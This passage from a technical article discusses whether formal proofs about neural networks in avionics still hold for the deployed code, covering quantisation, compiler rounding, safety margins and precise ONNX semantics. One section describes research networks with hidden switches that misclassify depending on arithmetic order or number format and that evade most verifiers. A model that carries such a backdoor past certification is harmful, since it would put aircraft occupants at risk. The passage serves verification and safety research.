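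Engineers can catch this mistake by deleting the condition on the output and running the verifier again, since it should then find an input immediately. That test doesn't catch a wrong unit. If the network expresses remaining life as a fraction between 0 and 1, it can never output 500, and the property again holds trivially. Engineers could find that error by lowering the threshold below an output they have already observed and confirming that the verifier reports a violation. DO-333 calls for a review against the original requirement, and that review should also cover the units.

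## Whether the proof still holds for the code on the aircraft

A checked proof of the right property is still about a mathematical function, not the binary that runs on the aircraft. Premise 5 of the argument for DO-333 credit is that the proved result also holds for that binary. For conventional software, engineers mainly have to justify the compiler's translation of the source code. A trained network is also transformed several times before compilation, and each transformation can change its outputs.

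### From the trained model to the executable

Engineers train networks in frameworks such as PyTorch, which don't suit an aircraft's computer, so they export the trained model. They often export it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that describes a network as a graph of operations with their weights. Other tools simplify the graph, reduce the precision of its numbers and generate source code.

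| Step | What happens | How an output can change |
|---|---|---|
| Export | A tool translates the model into an exchange format | The format's version of an operation may differ slightly from the framework's |
| Graph optimisation | A tool removes, merges or replaces operations | Merged weights round differently, and a replacement may compute a different function |
| Quantisation | A tool stores numbers with fewer bits | Each number moves to the nearest one the new format can hold |
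| Code generation | A tool turns the graph into source code | The code adds numbers in a particular order and approximates functions such as exponentials |
| Compilation | The compiler turns source code into a binary | Some instructions round less often than the source code implies |
| Execution | The aircraft's processor runs the binary | Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order, even from one run to the next |

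Compilation can change a result by introducing a fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes $xy + z$ and rounds once instead of twice. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, separate instructions round $1.01 \times 1.01 = 1.0201$ to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. The fused instruction rounds only after the subtraction and gives 0.0001.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) observed this effect on real hardware in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*. They took a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight and ran it on two avionics processors, in nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format. In eight combinations, the outputs on the test data were identical to the trained model's. The outputs differed in the ninth, where the compiler had used fused multiply-add instructions, and a stricter compiler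 setting removed the difference.

Replacing an operation can have a much larger effect. Networks of this type normally contain sigmoids, which need slow exponential calculations. Valot and colleagues replaced them with clamps, which leave values between 0 and 1 unchanged and set lower values to 0 and higher values to 1. For an input of 0, a sigmoid gives 0.5 and a clamp gives 0. The new network may need further training to recover its accuracy, and a proof about the original wouldn't apply to it.

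*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail in describing a network. The first has only the mathematical equations. The second adds the number format, the third adds the order of every operation, and the fourth adds how the hardware carries out the operations. Most network verifiers prove properties at the first level, but the aircraft's behaviour depends on all four.

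### What IMP-05 and IMP-06 require

Under IMP-05, the applicant develops the inference model's software and hardware with appropriate development assurance. For software, EASA points to AMC 20-115D, which recognises DO-178C for conventional code. DO-333 therefore applies as written to the program that runs the network, as it would under the draft ARP6983/ED-324. EASA adds that the guidance may need supplementing on issues such as memory management, and that GPUs will need separate guidance.

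One relevant proof comes from the helicopter project, where the engineers had to show that no intermediate value exceeds its permitted range. They used interval propagation with auto_LiRPA, the library that once had the pooling bug. They also limited the total size of the weights and stored them as parameter data, so they could later retrain the network without changing the code.

Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the model properties that must be preserved and verifies that conversion, optimisation and implementation haven't adversely altered them. Under IMP-01, the applicant also sets tolerances for the difference between the outputs of the trained model and the inference model. For IMP-06, EASA expects specific verification methods, such as formal methods, "to be necessary". For the model's robustness under LM-13, it calls formal methods only "promising".

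The difference is reasonable because the trained model completely specifies what the inference model should compute, whereas nobody has a complete specification of how a network should behave in fog. But the wording doesn't require proof. Elsewhere in the concept paper, EASA suggests that an applicant could show preservation by running the inference model on the same test data and getting the same results.

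The draft industry standard has a similar aim. Its main objective for implementation is "semantics preservation" on the final hardware, according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023). An applicant could achieve this by reproducing the training framework's arithmetic exactly, but Valot and colleagues consider that very costly, and the work would apply to only one version of the framework. The applicant could instead allow a small difference and show that it doesn't matter.

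### The margin rule

Let $f$ be the function in the proof and $\hat f$ the function that the aircraft's computer calculates. Suppose a verifier has proved that $f(x) \le c - m$ for every $x$ in the ODD, where $c$ is the required limit and $m$ is a margin. Suppose also that $|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le \delta$ for every such $x$, with $\delta \le m$. Then

$$\hat f(x) \;\le\; f(x) + \delta \;\le\; c - m + \delta \;\le\; c.$$

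Suppose a network that predicts a bearing's remaining life must never predict more than 500 hours. Engineers have proved that it never predicts more than 480, which leaves a margin of 20 hours. If deployment changes each prediction by at most half an hour, the version on the aircraft never predicts more than 480.5 hours, so it still meets the requirement.

A classifier needs twice the margin, because the winning score can fall by $\delta$ while another rises by $\delta$. If class $k$ wins in the proved model, then for any other class $j$

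$$\hat f_k(x) - \hat f_j(x) \;\ge\; f_k(x) - f_j(x) - 2\delta,$$

which is positive if the winning margin exceeds $2\delta$. Suppose the two highest scores are 4.0 and 3.7. With $\delta = 0.1$, the worst case is 3.9 against 3.8, and the answer stays the same. With $\delta = 0.2$, it is 3.8 against 3.9, and the other class wins. An ordinary local robustness proof shows only that the winning margin is above zero, so the engineers have to ask the verifier for a margin above $2\delta$. That property is harder to prove, and it fails for more inputs near decision boundaries.

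For a controller, small differences could build up over many steps, but an invariant set with a margin prevents this. In the earlier example, where the next state is $s/2$ and $s$ starts between −1 and 1, an implementation error of $e$ makes the next state $s/2 + e$. The state stays between −1 and 1 however long the system runs, as long as $e$ is always between −0.5 and 0.5.

Engineers also need to allow for rounding in the inputs. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.8 is slightly above 0.8, so if the proof covers inputs from 0.6 to 0.8, a reading at the top of that range can fall just outside it. Widening the range slightly before running the verifier solves this.

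### Finding a bound on the difference

For floating-point rounding, engineers can calculate $\delta$. A standard result in numerical analysis states that when a computer adds $n$ products, the rounding error is at most about

$$n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in the 32-bit format. The result holds for any order of addition, and with or without fused instructions, provided that no value overflows or becomes too small for the format.

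An example network has four layers and 100 inputs to each unit. Clamps keep the inputs to every layer between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights and bias of each unit add up to at most 2. Each layer then adds a rounding error of at most about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and can double the error from the layer before. After four layers, the total error is at most 15 times the rounding error of one layer, or about 0.00018. If an output of 1 means 1,000 hours, $\delta$ is 0.18 hours, far below the margin of 20 hours.

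The same method gives much worse bounds for quantisation. If the engineers store the weights as 8-bit numbers in steps of 1/64, rounding can change each weight by up to 1/128. For a unit with 100 inputs, that could shift the sum by 0.78, equivalent to 780 hours, in one layer. With 16-bit weights in steps of 1/16,384, the bound after four layers is about 46 hours, still more than twice the margin. Real errors are usually far smaller because many cancel, but a worst-case bound must cover the case where none do.

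A verifier can often find a tighter bound if the engineers combine the original and quantised networks into a single network that outputs the difference between them. The engineers can also avoid $\delta$ by proving the property of the quantised network directly. Integer addition doesn't round, so if nothing overflows, the order of addition doesn't change the sum. The proof still has to model any rounding between layers, where the program rescales its values. For a small network, proving the property directly is probably the most convincing approach, since the applicant then needs no margin for quantisation.

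Engineers can also measure the difference, as Valot and colleagues did in 2025 with an earlier version of the helicopter network. They first calculated how large a difference the accuracy requirements allowed. For example, the average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. The strictest requirement left a margin of only 0.008. The table shows the largest difference they found between each version and the trained model on 4,288 samples. They ran the 32-bit version on an avionics processor and the others on a server.

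| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

These measurements suit the requirements in that study, which are statistics calculated on test data. They are weaker support for a proof about every input, because the largest difference on 4,288 samples isn't a bound for the whole ODD. They also compare the deployed network with the trained model, which rounds its results, whereas most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Even if the two matched bit for bit, the applicant would still have to account for the trained model's rounding error. That error was probably tiny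 here, because the 64-bit version differed from the trained model by less than a millionth.

### Proofs that fail in deployed environments

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can give. They built networks whose behavior depends on the environment they run in, to show what can happen when nobody accounts for the difference between exact arithmetic and the deployed program.

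They added a hidden switch to a classifier for handwritten digits. The switch is a unit whose sum depends on how the computer adds. The hardest one to detect adds up 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$ and subtracts it. In double precision, a computer that works in that order gets 512. If it starts with $2^{53}$, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The rest of the network classifies digits correctly for one result and wrongly for the other.

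Three of these networks had switches that depend on the order of addition, and two had switches that depend on the number format. Szász and colleagues ran the three order-dependent networks in eight environments. With PyTorch on a GPU, one network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

They then tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and two from the CROWN family, in ten configurations on 100 images. The network would misclassify each image in some environment, so a practically sound verifier should not have certified any of them as robust.

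| Hidden switch | Configurations that certified no images | Configurations that missed the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 0 | 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 10 | 0 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 | 6 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 | 10 |

The hardest switch did not trigger in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still catch it, because engineers can rarely list every order of operations that a complex environment might use. This argument is strong for GPUs but much weaker for an avionics processor that runs generated code with fixed loops. They also point out that bound propagation is practically sound if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.

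The margin rule would also have caught this switch. The absolute values of its terms sum to about $2^{54}$, and $u$ is $2^{-53}$ in double precision, so the formula gives an error bound of about 1,000 for a sum of 512 terms. No proof would have enough margin to cover that. Szász and colleagues don't propose a practically sound verifier, but adding an order-independent error bound to an existing proof looks feasible for ordinary networks with moderate weights.

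A trained network that the applicant bought from a supplier could bring such a switch onto an aircraft. EASA's concept paper applies IMP-06 to purchased models too.

### A precise meaning for the network file

To bound $\delta$, engineers have to know exactly what $f$ is, and an ONNX file doesn't always specify that. Valot and colleagues found that ONNX's definitions of operations sometimes lack critical details, and that ONNX doesn't define what happens when a result exceeds the range of its number format. The definitions also keep changing. By 2023, ONNX's set of operations had gone through 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates (*Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters*, 2023). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies these informal and changing definitions as a weakness in the foundations of network verification.

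The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is preparing a restricted, precisely defined version of the format for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. In January 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* described the group as "still embryonic". The group has since produced its first formal results. *Dependable AI*, from Critical Software, another member, announces two papers accepted for 2026 conferences.

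The first paper describes individual operations at two levels. The upper level is a mathematical definition, and the lower level is an implementation with details such as how the program stores arrays. The paper proves that the implementation matches the definition, and C code can be extracted from the implementation. The second paper does the same for whole graphs. Its upper level leaves the order of execution open, and its lower level is an implementation proved to be deterministic and correct.

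This work has yet to produce a standard that an applicant could cite. The public files for the first paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, cover only a subset of ONNX operations, and their only complete model is a logistic regression, much simpler than the networks in the preceding examples. However, some toolmakers are already preparing for the new format. DATE's *Performance first, trust later?*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk, describes the code generation tool Aidge as an early adopter.

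Valot and colleagues (2026) call the approach promising but doubt that it will be practical without qualified tools to read and write the files. They also object that fixing the algorithm for each operation rules out optimisations for particular hardware. Critical Software suggests using the verified code as a reference against which engineers test faster versions. That would keep the optimisations, but only tests would support the faster version unless the engineers also bound how far it can differ from the reference.

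Extending such proofs to more operations, and to the compiled code, may soon take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. Inference code should suit the same approach because it consists mostly of short, regular loops, although its proofs would also have to cover numerical accuracy.
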